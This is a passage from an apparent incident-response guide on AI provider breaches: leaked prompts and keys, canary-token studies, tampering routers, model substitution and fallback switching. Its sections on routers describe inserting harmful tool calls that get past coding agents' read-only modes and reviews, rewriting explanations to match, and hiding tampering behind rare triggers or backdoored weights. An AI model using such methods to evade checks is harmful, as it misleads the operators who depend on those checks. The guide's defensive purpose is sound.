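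The specification of 28 July 2026 drops these protocol sessions. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), written a month before the release, reports that the specification also removes server-initiated prompts and requires OAuth 2.1, a standard for issuing access tokens. The change wouldn't have prevented the theft at Mittwald, because the stolen tokens were logins to the control panel, and an MCP server that acts for customers still needs a credential like that.

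The session ID no longer links requests in the log, so the operator has to link them another way. The shop's server could record the account, the hash of the token and a task identifier from the designer's application, but it shouldn't rely on that identifier alone, since an attacker can send any value. SC Media also reports two warnings from the internet infrastructure company Akamai. The first is that a request's HTTP headers can disagree with its body, which may let an attacker past a security check that reads only one of them. The log should therefore record the tool named in each, and the server should reject a request where they differ. The second is that the headers can contain sensitive data. Gateways and load balancers often log headers, so an operator that redacts its MCP log may still be storing customers' secrets in an ordinary web log.

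You can't revoke access by ending a protocol session, because the protocol no longer has sessions. Each request is independent and any copy of the server can answer it, so every copy has to stop accepting the revoked token. If the shop runs six copies and one keeps using an old list of valid tokens for ten minutes, a thief may get through on roughly one request in six during that time.

Clients now hold some of the information that servers used to store. A shop's server, for example, might send a designer's half-finished order to her assistant as a block of data, which the assistant returns with the next request. Akamai warns that attackers could alter such data to hijack a workflow or reach other people's information. The server should sign each block, tie it to one account and give it a short lifetime. Cancelling the designer's token doesn't cancel the block, so staff also need a way to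 replace the signing key. Replacing it invalidates every outstanding block, so designers would lose their half-finished orders.

An operator that still accepts older clients needs both procedures, and should log which protocol version each request uses. Otherwise staff may cancel the tokens and leave an old session open.

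## When a model provider leaks prompts or keys

If an intruder copies the furniture shop's prompts from its model provider, the shop can stop sending prompts, cancel its keys and replace every secret the prompts contained. Staff can start most of this before the provider explains what happened, as long as the shop kept its own copies of what it sent. The shop can't fix the security flaw or search the provider's systems.

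### What the provider and the companies in between may hold

| What they hold | Why they have it | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | To run the model, and often for logs, abuse checks and testing | Read internal documents, and use any password or key in the text |
| Uploaded files | So that later requests can refer to them | Read whole contracts or spreadsheets |
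| The customer's API key | To identify who is calling | Run models at the customer's expense and, at some providers, open stored files |
| The customer's keys for other providers | So that a gateway or console can pass requests on | Run up bills at several companies |
| Account and billing data | To send invoices and give support | Write convincing fraudulent emails |

A breach may involve only one of these rows. OpenAI told customers about an intrusion at Mixpanel, which supplied web analytics for its developer site. The intruder got limited data about some users, but no prompts, API keys or payment details, so customers had to watch for fraudulent emails but didn't need to replace their keys. Braintrust, a platform for testing AI applications, told all customers to replace their API keys after an intruder got into one of its cloud accounts, and described this as a precaution, according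 to Secure Blink.

A router or gateway can read everything that passes through it. Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the router, but the router has to decrypt it to forward it. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes researchers who sent fake cloud credentials through free routers. Seventeen routers later interacted with the credentials, and one drained the funds from a cryptocurrency key the researchers had planted.

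The retention terms can differ even for two people using the same agent. *Who Reads Your Prompts*, meshintelligence's comparison of six providers, points out that the login a developer uses for Claude Code determines which terms apply. The inventory therefore has to record the account behind each agent as well as the tool's name.

### Why agents' prompts contain secrets

An agent's prompts can contain secrets the user never typed, because the agent's host adds whatever the tools return. If a coding agent opens a settings file to find out why a program can't reach its database, the database password goes to the model provider with the next request.

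The host repeats the conversation in every prompt, so if the agent asks for a file containing the password on the third call of a 40-call task, the remaining 37 prompts will include that password. Similarly, if a customer pastes a password into a ticket, it goes to the provider in nearly every call the shop's support agent makes about that ticket. The provider also receives policies, order histories and staff notes this way.

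Secrets can also end up in a model's reasoning. The OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a weakness in the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which return some of a model's reasoning as encrypted blocks. Researchers found that weaker models could extract the contents, including API keys and passwords. Rankiteo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google LLM APIs vulnerability Exposes Hidden Reasoning Traces* counts 182 credentials in 315,320 blocks. The blocks came from public logs, so an organisation that has shared its agents' logs should check the original prompts for secrets too.

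### Two million prompts with fake secrets

The security company Dragos spent several months finding out who reads prompts after a customer sends them. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the company put canary tokens into two million prompts and found three breached providers, theft of prompts and ignored zero-data-retention settings. The test worked as follows:

1. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, hostnames, web links and passwords. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged every action.
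2. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services and recorded the model, router and privacy setting for each one.
3. When somebody used a secret, Dragos looked up which prompt had contained it.

Dragos also mapped the routes that prompts took, using two methods described in KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time of the fetch. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the next company's error message in its own, so the nested messages showed the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

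The largest theft involved a couple of hundred AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in exactly one request to one provider, during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker took every request from those periods. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. That explanation fits the pattern well, but the provider hasn't publicly confirmed it.

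The earliest of the three breaches dates from mid-July. One attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers at once, because keys sent to both were used together from a single rented server. None of the three providers knew about the intrusion until Dragos told them, so a contract requiring prompt notice of a breach wouldn't have helped their customers during those months.

Dragos also found people reading prompts without breaking in. On an open marketplace for running models, sellers offered the lowest price, turned on logging and collected the requests they received. Some of these sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them over SSH, typing each attempt by hand. Customers' requests could reach the marketplace without their choosing it, because one router was quietly forwarding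 some of its traffic there. The router's operator told Dragos that this had stopped.

The study doesn't measure how common theft is. A couple of hundred stolen keys among two million prompts is about one in 10,000. But Dragos spread its prompts over many services, and the theft rate at the provider in the largest case was 100% while the thief was copying. The count of three cases is also a minimum, because a thief who keeps prompts without trying the keys never triggers an alert.

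### What a triggered token proves

When someone logs in with a canary key, the owner knows that somebody obtained the text of one particular request. The theft happened between that request and the login. At some providers in Dragos's study, this interval was only a few hours.

If several companies handled a prompt, a single token doesn't identify which one leaked it, so testers need to send different tokens by different routes. Suppose the shop sends one set directly to provider A, a second through a gateway to A, and a third through the same gateway to provider B. If somebody uses keys from both sets that went to A but none from the set that went to B, the leak is probably at A or at a company behind it. If keys from both gateway sets turn up but none from the direct set do, the gateway is the likelier source.

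The owner's list of tokens could also leak. Dragos's results make this unlikely for the largest theft, because the stolen keys were concentrated in short periods at one provider, while Dragos's list contained keys from every provider and every month.

A fetched link is weaker evidence of theft than a login. A provider's safety software may open links to check them, and a model that accepts images may need to fetch one from a link. Some security tools also test whether keys they find are live, so one identity check doesn't prove theft. The attackers in Dragos's study left much less doubt because they listed storage folders, searched for more passwords, tried to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense and tried to add their own users so they could return.

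A link opened weeks after it was sent in a prompt can reveal that somebody stored the data. Dragos found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had fetched links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of these prompts, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link. KBY Technologies infers that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt, though a stored copy of the link would have been enough.

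Customers can use the same method on their own providers, as Dragos recommends. The shop could send separate test prompts with a different fake key for each route, and have any use of a key alert the analyst. Test prompts are less likely to cause false alarms than real ones, because a coding agent that reads a fake key in its instructions may try it. If a thief takes 1% of requests at random, there is a 95% chance that they take at least one of 299 test prompts. The analyst gets an alert only if the thief tries the key, so a month without alerts doesn't prove that nobody is reading the prompts.

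### How the companies responded

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to companies that host models. On 22 November, three days after Dragos published its report, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers. It also withdrew the zero-data-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which offers one model at one provider. Some of these endpoints had appeared in the researchers' findings, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. It notified customers who might be affected and is adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing. Providers must pass a check before an endpoint gets the label back.

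OpenRouter says the tests showed no breach of its own systems. By 1 December it still hadn't named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Dragos hasn't named its three either, and they may not be the same companies. Customers who received no notice can't look up whether their provider is among them.

OpenRouter links to notices from the hosting companies Novita, Phala and Together AI, and says that other affected providers have published nothing. Two days after OpenRouter's announcement, the Chinese AI company MiniMax gave its own explanation, which *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) summarises. MiniMax's security monitoring had been extracting links from some requests that other companies forwarded to it, including requests marked for zero data retention. It stored the links in a security log and automatically opened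 some of them. MiniMax switched the system off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the links. Apart from the opening of links, it found no disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders in the requests it examined.

Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious. It told customers who had used MiniMax M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash on its platform to treat all secrets sent to those models as leaked. This advice is safer to follow because MiniMax's finding covers only the requests it examined, and because a link can itself be a secret if it lets anyone who has it open a shared document or reset a password.

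### What zero data retention does and doesn't cover

If a provider honors zero data retention, an attacker who breaks in later can't steal prompts it has already processed. The policy doesn't protect prompts from an attacker who copies them as they arrive. In two of the three breaches, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention. As Dragos explained, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside" (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

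The promise to protect a prompt can also fail when the request passes between companies. A customer may have an agreement with a router, and the router with a hosting company that forwards the request to the laboratory that built the model. Dragos found that prompts sent to American hosting companies triggered the Chinese laboratory's link-fetching software. The customer's setting protects the prompt only if every company that handles the request receives the setting and obeys it.

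Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, argues that this was not a security breach, because the system worked as designed and some providers broke their promises. That describes the sellers who logged requests, but not the three providers where attackers were stealing data. Rašić advises customers to restrict their settings to specific providers they have chosen. This is good advice because it removes unknown companies from the route and makes it much easier to establish later who received a prompt. However, it gives no protection if an attacker has compromised the chosen provider.

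Turning off training in OpenRouter's account settings excludes providers that train on prompts, but still allows those that store them. To exclude providers that store prompts, a customer has to change `provider.data_collection` from the default, `allow`, to `deny`. Setting `provider.zdr` to `true` restricts requests to endpoints labeled zero-data-retention. Dragos recommends checking that a privacy setting changes where requests go.

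Running a model on the organisation's own computers keeps prompts away from outside companies. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks most teams should run models locally only for their most sensitive work.

### Together AI: a test collection that leaked

Together AI hosts models for other companies. In Together AI's *Security event*, published on 21 November, it told customers about a leak of some prompts they had sent in June and July 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, sets out how it happened:

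1. Together AI collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing. They came from requests to three models (MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6), mainly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July. The company says that it had authorised the collection.
2. It stored the samples in a private repository on Hugging Face.
3. An AI coding agent working on one of the company's public projects, *xorl*, committed a credential to the project's GitHub repository. The credential opened the private repository.
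4. An outsider found the credential and downloaded the samples.

The outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. Five of the credentials in the samples were decoys planted by security researchers.

The prompts had been copied from the system that runs the models to a test collection on another company's platform. One published credential was enough to open them there, so nobody had to break into the original system. A customer who asks a provider only about its production logs could get an accurate, reassuring answer that leaves out such a copy, so the question has to cover every copy.

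Together AI later reverted the commit, but a reverted commit normally stays in the repository's history, and the credential works until its issuer revokes it. An organisation whose coding agent commits a credential should have it revoked before cleaning up the repository.

Late disclosure can also leave customers without the records they need to check what leaked. The company disclosed the leak 150 days after the first of the four main sampling dates and 130 days after the last. If the furniture shop had been a customer and kept the full text of its prompts for 90 days, its oldest copy at disclosure would have been from 23 August. With no prompts from June or July to search, it would have had to replace every credential that its agent could have read in those months.

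A small index kept for a year or more is better than a longer archive, which would also solve this but would give thieves more to steal. The shop's logging software already replaces each known secret with an identifier, so the index could record which identifiers went to which provider on which dates. It would contain no secret values or customers' text, but it would omit any secrets the software doesn't recognise.

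### OpenCode Console: deleting a key doesn't revoke it

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. Its Console is a website where users manage their accounts and can store keys from model providers. A breach of the Console on 16 October 2026 exposed the keys of 1.4% of its users.

Deleting a key in the Console removed the Console's copy but didn't revoke the key at the model provider, which had issued it and continued to accept it from anyone who had it. A user who saw the key disappear from the page could assume the problem was over and go on paying for a thief's requests.

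Thieves can easily run up charges on a stolen model key. Help Net Security reports that when researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in Chinese forums and chat groups, other people used it to generate 100 million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge). At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $500, which is too little to trigger a spending alert set at $1,000.

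Replacing a key after a console breach is clearly worthwhile, even for users who haven't been notified and are probably unaffected. At a 1.4% risk, if a thief could spend $2,000 on a stolen key before reaching a limit, the expected loss is $28, not counting any data the key opens. Replacing the key takes a few minutes.

### The customer's steps

Staff should list every workflow that used the affected provider, whether directly or through a router. A customer that has signed up only with OpenRouter may still have sent prompts to Together AI, and the router's activity records may show which requests went there. The search should cover the whole period in the notice. Together AI's samples came mainly from four days, so a customer who checked only those days could miss some.

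**The customer should stop sending requests to the provider, then revoke its API keys at the issuer.** Each request carries the customer's key along with the prompt, so an attacker who copies whole requests as they arrive may get both. If the attacker is still there, a replacement key will leak the first time it is used. The customer should therefore wait to issue a new key until the provider has closed the attacker's way in. Suspending the provider also protects the customer from an intruder who might alter answers. If the key leaked only through a console, the customer can issue a new one immediately and keep it out of the console.

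| How the shop reaches the model | Who handles the prompts | Where to revoke the key |
|---|---|---|
| An account with the provider | The provider, and any company it forwards requests to | At the provider |
| An account with a router, which pays the provider | The router, the provider and any company between them | At the router, because the provider doesn't receive the shop's key |
| A router or console that stores the shop's provider key | The provider, and the router or console if it forwards the prompts | At the provider first, then at the router or console |

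Staff should send a request with the old key and confirm that the provider refuses it. They should also review the full list of keys and users at the provider, because a thief who obtained an administrator's key may have created others.

Staff should search the saved prompts, answers and tool results for secrets and personal data. The most reliable method is to have software look for exact matches to each credential in the company's password store. A second search looks for patterns, since many kinds of key begin with fixed letters. Passwords that customers made up have no pattern, so staff also need to search for phrases such as "my password is" and for private links. They should record whose personal data the prompts contained so they can decide whom to notify.

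Staff should search the saved prompts for secrets on a computer without internet access, using ordinary software or a model that runs locally. Sending the prompts to another hosted model would expose every secret in them again. To estimate how much the search misses, staff can add 50 fake secrets to a copy of the prompts. If the search finds 40 of the fakes, and they resemble the real secrets, it probably misses about a fifth of the real ones too.

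The shop should rotate every secret it finds by issuing a new value and cancelling the old one, starting with keys that can move money or create other keys. It can't change a customer's password at another company, so it has to tell the customer. It also has to keep the new secrets out of prompts. For example, a tool can keep the database password on its server and give the agent only the query results.

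Staff should check usage and spending on each service that a leaked secret could open, starting from the date of the first affected prompt. Judging by what the thieves did with Dragos's keys, staff checking AWS should look for new users, new keys, AI models that nobody on the staff switched on, and searches of password stores. Replacing the original key doesn't remove a user the thieves added, just as changing a password doesn't remove an added SSH key.

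Published signs of an attacker can help detect a compromised account but can't rule out a compromise. From 1 November, one of the attackers in the Dragos study used ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing tool, and its name appeared in the AWS logs. Only a small share of the attacker's traffic included the name, so a search for "artex" could find nothing in an account that the attacker had used.

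### Estimating how many secrets leaked

In this invented example, the shop's provider announces that an outsider downloaded 1% of all requests from four days in July. The shop handles 2,000 tickets a day with ten model calls each, so it sent 80,000 prompts over the four days, and the outsider has about 800 of them. The search finds 40 different working secrets. Each appears in eight prompts because the host resends the conversation with each model call, and no prompt contains more than one secret.

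It is tempting to take 1% of 40 and conclude that the thief probably has none. But each secret had eight chances of being sampled. If the provider picked requests independently at rate *s*, the chance that a given secret leaked is

1 − (1 − *s*)^8

At 1%, that is about 7.7%, so the thief can expect to have three of the 40 secrets.

| Share of requests sampled | Chance that a given secret leaked | Expected number leaked, out of 40 | Chance that at least one leaked |
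|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.3 | 27% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 3.1 | 96% |
| 10% | 57% | 23 | Almost 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 40 | 100% |

The answer also depends on what the provider sampled. If it picked 1% of conversations instead of 1% of requests, and each secret was in one conversation, the expected number of leaked secrets falls to 0.4 and the chance of at least one leak to 33%. If the notice gives a percentage without specifying requests or conversations, the shop can't tell which figures apply.

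Even with a precise estimate, the shop doesn't know which secrets to replace. If exactly three of the 40 leaked and staff replace three at random, they have a one in 9,880 chance of picking the right ones. Replacing 20 at random covers all three only about 12% of the time. Unless the provider can produce the actual sample, the shop has to treat all 40 as stolen. Replacing them takes ten hours at 15 minutes each. The estimate still helps the shop decide how urgently to do this and whether to call in extra staff.

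If the provider produces the sample, staff can replace the secrets in it first. They should stop there only if the provider's records show that the thief had access to nothing else.

### Questions for the provider

The shop should send the provider written questions on the first day, with a deadline for each answer. It should record when it sent them and when replies arrived, since early answers often change.

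1. Between what times, in UTC, could the outsider read our data, and when did you close the way in?
2. Which of our accounts, keys and models were involved?
3. Did the outsider get whole requests, including keys and files, or only part of them?
4. If you took a sample, how did you choose it, and can you send us our part?
5. Did it include requests marked for zero data retention?
6. Where else do copies of our prompts exist, including test collections, security logs and backups?
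7. Which other companies received our prompts?
8. Which records support these answers, and have you suspended their deletion?

The first two answers are the most urgent, because the shop needs them to find the right prompts and decide when it is safe to issue a new key. If they haven't arrived after 24 hours, the shop should assume that every key and every prompt it sent through that company is affected, and start replacing the secrets.

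## When a model's answers cannot be trusted or the provider must be dropped

Replacing every leaked secret doesn't protect the furniture shop if an intruder can also change the model's answers. Those answers contain the support agent's tool calls, and the agent's host carries them out without checking who wrote them. This can go wrong in three ways:

- Altered answers: an intermediary, or an intruder in its systems, changes an answer on its way back, for example by adding a refund.
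- Model substitution: a service answers with a different model from the one it advertises, usually a cheaper one.
- Replaced weights: somebody changes the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so that the model itself behaves differently.

If only the route to the model is compromised, the organization can keep the model and connect to its provider directly. If the weights may have changed, the organization needs a clean copy from another host or a different model.

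### Routers that alter answers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers bought from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid and eight free routers, about 2% of the total, inserted malicious code into answers, and two used triggers to avoid detection. Most of the routers tested were free, so this rate is weak evidence about the gateways that companies usually buy.

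*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what coding agents do with altered answers. The researchers built a router that inserted one harmful tool call into each run. They tried each of 400 such calls on three programming tasks, using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. None of the agents' own settings they tested blocked any of the calls. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it relies on an instruction to the model, which an inserted call bypasses. Built-in reviews also failed, because the review requests went through the same router.

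The researchers tested two extra safeguards in Claude Code. A list of approved web domains and packages stopped 31–44% of the harmful calls, and a separate model that reviewed each call, reached without using the router, stopped 39–64%. Both also blocked harmless calls. Changing the model behind the router didn't help. The agents' task success rate fell by only 1 to 7 percentage points, so users might not notice anything wrong. Three tasks are too few for precise percentages, but a result of zero for every agent and setting is unlikely to be due to chance.

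A responder who suspects a router should bypass it, because switching to another model through the same router still sends traffic through it. Anyone approving an action should read the tool call itself, because a router that alters the call can also rewrite the explanation to match.

### Testing for a different model

When a service supplies a different model from the one advertised, the cause is often fraud by a reseller rather than an intrusion. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers used in academic research and tested eight models at three of them. Fingerprinting, which compares answers to chosen questions with those of known models, suggested that 11 of the 24 endpoints were not serving the advertised model.

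Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test of its identity at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. The cause is unknown, but an identity check alone would have missed the drop, so customers should also test the model on the tasks they need it for.

With access to both the official service and the intermediary, a customer can compare them directly. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, do this with obscure factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, to which it keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one. Other models give that answer less often. The test has three steps:

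1. Collect questions that the official model answers consistently.
2. Ask the official model again and record how often its answers differ from the first set.
3. Put the same questions to the intermediary, and flag it if its answers differ significantly more often.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the official answers changed on 4.3% of 681 questions. At one reseller, 47.9% of the answers differed.

The method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense for a reseller, with no false alarms in 16 tests of genuine models. Once the questions exist, a test costs at most $0.67. The method also flagged 7 of 28 real endpoints, though the cause can't be determined from a flag alone. When the intermediary swapped only some requests, the method reached a 95% detection rate only if the swapped share was at least 15% to 55%, depending on the models.

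*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for partial substitution. It uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer is, then counts the answers that remain very surprising after allowing for ordinary differences in settings. With 200 requests and 10% of them swapped, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. When only 5% were swapped, the median detection rate was about 55%. It detected one substitute only 7% of the time, even when that model answered a quarter of the requests. The test needs public weights, so the shop couldn't use it on a closed model.

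These methods are much less useful against altered tool calls, because the genuine model may have written everything else. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a statistical comparison flagged only 54.2% of runs in which a router had altered an answer and disguised the change.

### Fixed prompts, signatures and hashes

If the provider itself may be compromised, a customer can't safely use its official service as a standard of comparison and needs answers saved before the incident. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for short prompts where two first words are almost equally likely. Even a slight change to the model can alter how often each word appears, which the customer can check by sending the prompts repeatedly. They tested this on 131 endpoints, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier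 methods that also use only the text of the answers. Where a provider reveals the probability of each word, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that one-word requests can detect a single step of further training.

A detected change may come from a model update, a hardware change or a mistake by the provider rather than an attack. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. The shop should ask the provider whether it changed anything, and restrict the agent until it gets an answer.

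Three other checks give firmer evidence about a narrower question.

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The provider signs each tool call | Nobody changed the call after the provider signed it | Whether the model was sound, and any text outside the signed part |
| The router runs on attested hardware | The router is running a particular program | Whether that program is harmless, and whether the provider is honest |
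| The customer compares a hash of downloaded weights | The file matches the one its publisher released | Whether the publisher's model was safe |

In tests by Luo and colleagues, a small program on the customer's side rejected every altered call and no genuine ones in 694 responses, and added about 3 milliseconds per request. They signed the calls at their own gateway because model providers don't currently offer signatures. The customer also has to get the program and the provider's public key through a channel the router doesn't control.

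Attested hardware works without the provider's help. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, put the part of a router that handles prompts inside a protected area of the processor, which the router's operator can't read or change. The hardware produces signed proof of which program is running there, and the customer's software checks this proof before sending a prompt. This adds about 6 milliseconds. Someone still has to read the program, but that is manageable at 851 lines.

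Hashes help only organisations that run a model themselves. The expected hash should come from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who replaces the file can also replace a hash next to it. A signature from the publisher is better. CoSAI (2026) lists guidance on signing model files among its publications. Staff should also check any adapter, a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour.

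### Why a rare trigger can pass every check

As Xie and colleagues explain, an attacker can set a router to alter answers only when a request contains a particular tool name or keyword, or after a certain number of requests, so an auditor's test prompts may get only normal answers. If a router alters one request in 10,000 at random, 200 test requests will miss the tampering 98% of the time. Sending more tests won't help if the trigger is a phrase that none of them contains.

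Weights can also hide a trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it could be a combination of ordinary words, a date or something that builds up over several turns. There are too many combinations to test, and a model that passes in a chat window may behave differently inside an agent with tools. Tracking small changes in the model's answers is more likely to find a trigger, because training one into a model would probably shift some of its other answers too. But tracking can't show what the trigger does, and it finds nothing if the trigger was already there when the customer saved the first answers.

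A valid signature or matching hash won't detect a trigger in the publisher's own model. The shop should therefore keep its refund cap and its delay on emails to new recipients even after a provider passes every test.

### Restricting, switching or stopping

The right response depends on the kind of breach and on what the agent can do without approval.

| What happened | Agent that only reads and drafts | Agent that sends, pays or changes records |
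|---|---|---|
| An intermediary may have altered answers | Connect to the provider directly | Stop, then restart over a direct connection |
| A reseller substituted another model | Have staff check the drafts until a new route is ready | Move to a direct connection or the fallback model |
| An intruder may have altered answers or weights at the provider | Move to the fallback model | Stop, then start the fallback model read-only |
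| The provider leaked stored prompts, and the intruder had no access to live answers | Resume once the leak is closed and the keys are new | Do the same, but require approval until the provider has explained the breach |
| The provider withdrew the model | Wait, or use the fallback model | Use the fallback model, with approval at first |

How long an agent can stay off depends on how much harm the interruption does. If staff needed five minutes per ticket, answering the shop's 2,000 daily tickets by hand would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The shop can manage an hour without the agent, but not two weeks. An agent that writes a monthly report can stay off until the provider has explained what happened. A hospital that routes urgent messages with an agent needs a manual procedure as well as a fallback model, in case both models are unavailable.

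If the shop keeps using the provider under restrictions, staff should remove the agent's refund credential, because an instruction not to issue refunds gives no protection when the model's answers cannot be trusted. They should also check every action the agent took while its answers were suspect.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

A customer can suddenly lose access to a model even without a breach. On Friday, 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the order arrived that afternoon and didn't specify the national security concerns. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate. According to The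 Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026), Anthropic believed the government had acted after finding a possible jailbreak, a way to get round Fable 5's safety limits.

The government then lifted the controls, and Anthropic planned to start restoring Fable on 1 July and Mythos later, according to *Trump Administration Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic’s AI Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Customers had been without Fable for almost three weeks.

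Mitchell says many businesses had built the models into their products, but there seems to be no published account of how any of them coped or how well a fallback model performed. Fable had been widely available only since that week, so relatively few workflows can have depended on it. Losing a model that customers had used for a year would probably have been much more disruptive.

The episode does show how little warning a customer may get. Customers had no time on a Friday evening to negotiate a contract, rewrite prompts and run tests. The order named only two models, so an older Anthropic model could have served as a fallback. That wouldn't be enough after a breach of Anthropic itself, so the shop's fallback should come from a different provider.

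### Making the switch

The shop should complete the first three steps before an incident and repeat the tests whenever either model changes.

1. Set up a separate account, key and route. Staff should check which company actually runs the fallback model, because two services with different names may use the same router or host.
2. Adapt the prompts and tool formats. Providers differ in how they describe tools and return tool calls, and models differ in how they read instructions. A model that enters 50 in a field measured in pence will refund 50p instead of £50.
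3. Test ordinary tasks and hostile ones. Saved tickets with known correct outcomes show whether the model can do the work, and tickets with hidden instructions show how easily an attacker can mislead it.
4. Start read-only. The agent drafts replies while staff compare them with the tickets. It should use a clean copy of its memory.
5. Restore actions in stages, with a person approving every refund and address change.

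In this invented example, the shop tests its fallback model on 500 saved tickets and 100 hostile ones, using dummy tools.

| Result | Usual model | Fallback, old prompts | Fallback, adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 470 (94%) | 395 (79%) | 450 (90%) |
| Passed to a person | 20 (4%) | 45 (9%) | 35 (7%) |
| Wrong | 10 (2%) | 60 (12%) | 15 (3%) |
| Wrong refunds and address changes, included above | 2 | 25 | 4 |
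| Hidden instructions followed, out of 100 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

With the old prompts, the fallback model would make 240 mistakes a day over 2,000 tickets, compared with 40 for the usual model. Adapting the prompts cuts the fallback model's mistakes to 60 a day. That improvement, from 60 errors in 500 tickets to 15, is unlikely to be chance, though the remaining gap between 15 and the usual model's 10 could easily be. Staff would also receive 60 more tickets a day, adding five hours of work at five minutes each.

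The adapted prompts barely improved results on the hostile tickets. With a 4% failure rate, the shop should require approval for refunds and address changes while it uses the fallback model. It should also let the agent reply only to the person who opened the ticket. Approval also catches ordinary mistakes. At the tested rate, the fallback model would attempt 16 wrong refunds or address changes a day. If reviewers caught three-quarters of them, four would get through, compared with eight from the usual model without approval.

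### Going back or leaving for good

As with a compromised MCP server, the shop can return to its old provider once the provider has explained the breach, including which answers were at risk. Staff should then repeat the fixed prompts and task tests, and restart the agent read-only, as they did with the fallback model.

If the provider can't say whether anyone altered the model's answers, the shop shouldn't give that model unsupervised access to money again. The same applies if an outsider discovered the breach and the provider still has no way to detect another. A lower price is a poor reason to stay, because the shop would have to pay people to check the model's work.

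Before closing the account, staff should export the usage records, stored answers and any files that exist only there. They should cancel every key immediately but keep the account open until the investigation ends. They should wait until then to ask the provider to delete the shop's prompts and confirm the deletion in writing. If the shop has trained a model further on the provider's platform, it usually can't take that model elsewhere, so it should keep its own copy of the training examples.

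## Who must be told, and by when

The shortest legal deadline for reporting an incident is four hours, and the deadlines run while staff are still replacing keys and testing a fallback model. The playbook should therefore list in advance which reporting duties apply. The times that staff record with an incident's severity will help show when each reporting period began.

### The duties most likely to apply

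Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of essential services, and DORA is an EU regulation for financial firms.

| Rule | Who is bound | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controllers | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | When the controller becomes aware | 72 hours, to the regulator |
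| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processors | Any personal data breach | When the processor becomes aware | Without undue delay, to the controller |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controllers | A breach likely to put people at high risk | When the controller becomes aware | Without undue delay, to the people affected |
| NIS2, Article 23 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud services | A significant incident | When the organisation becomes aware | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later |
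| DORA, Article 19 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major technology incident | When the firm classifies it as major | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 after becoming aware; fuller reports follow |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property | When the provider becomes aware | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
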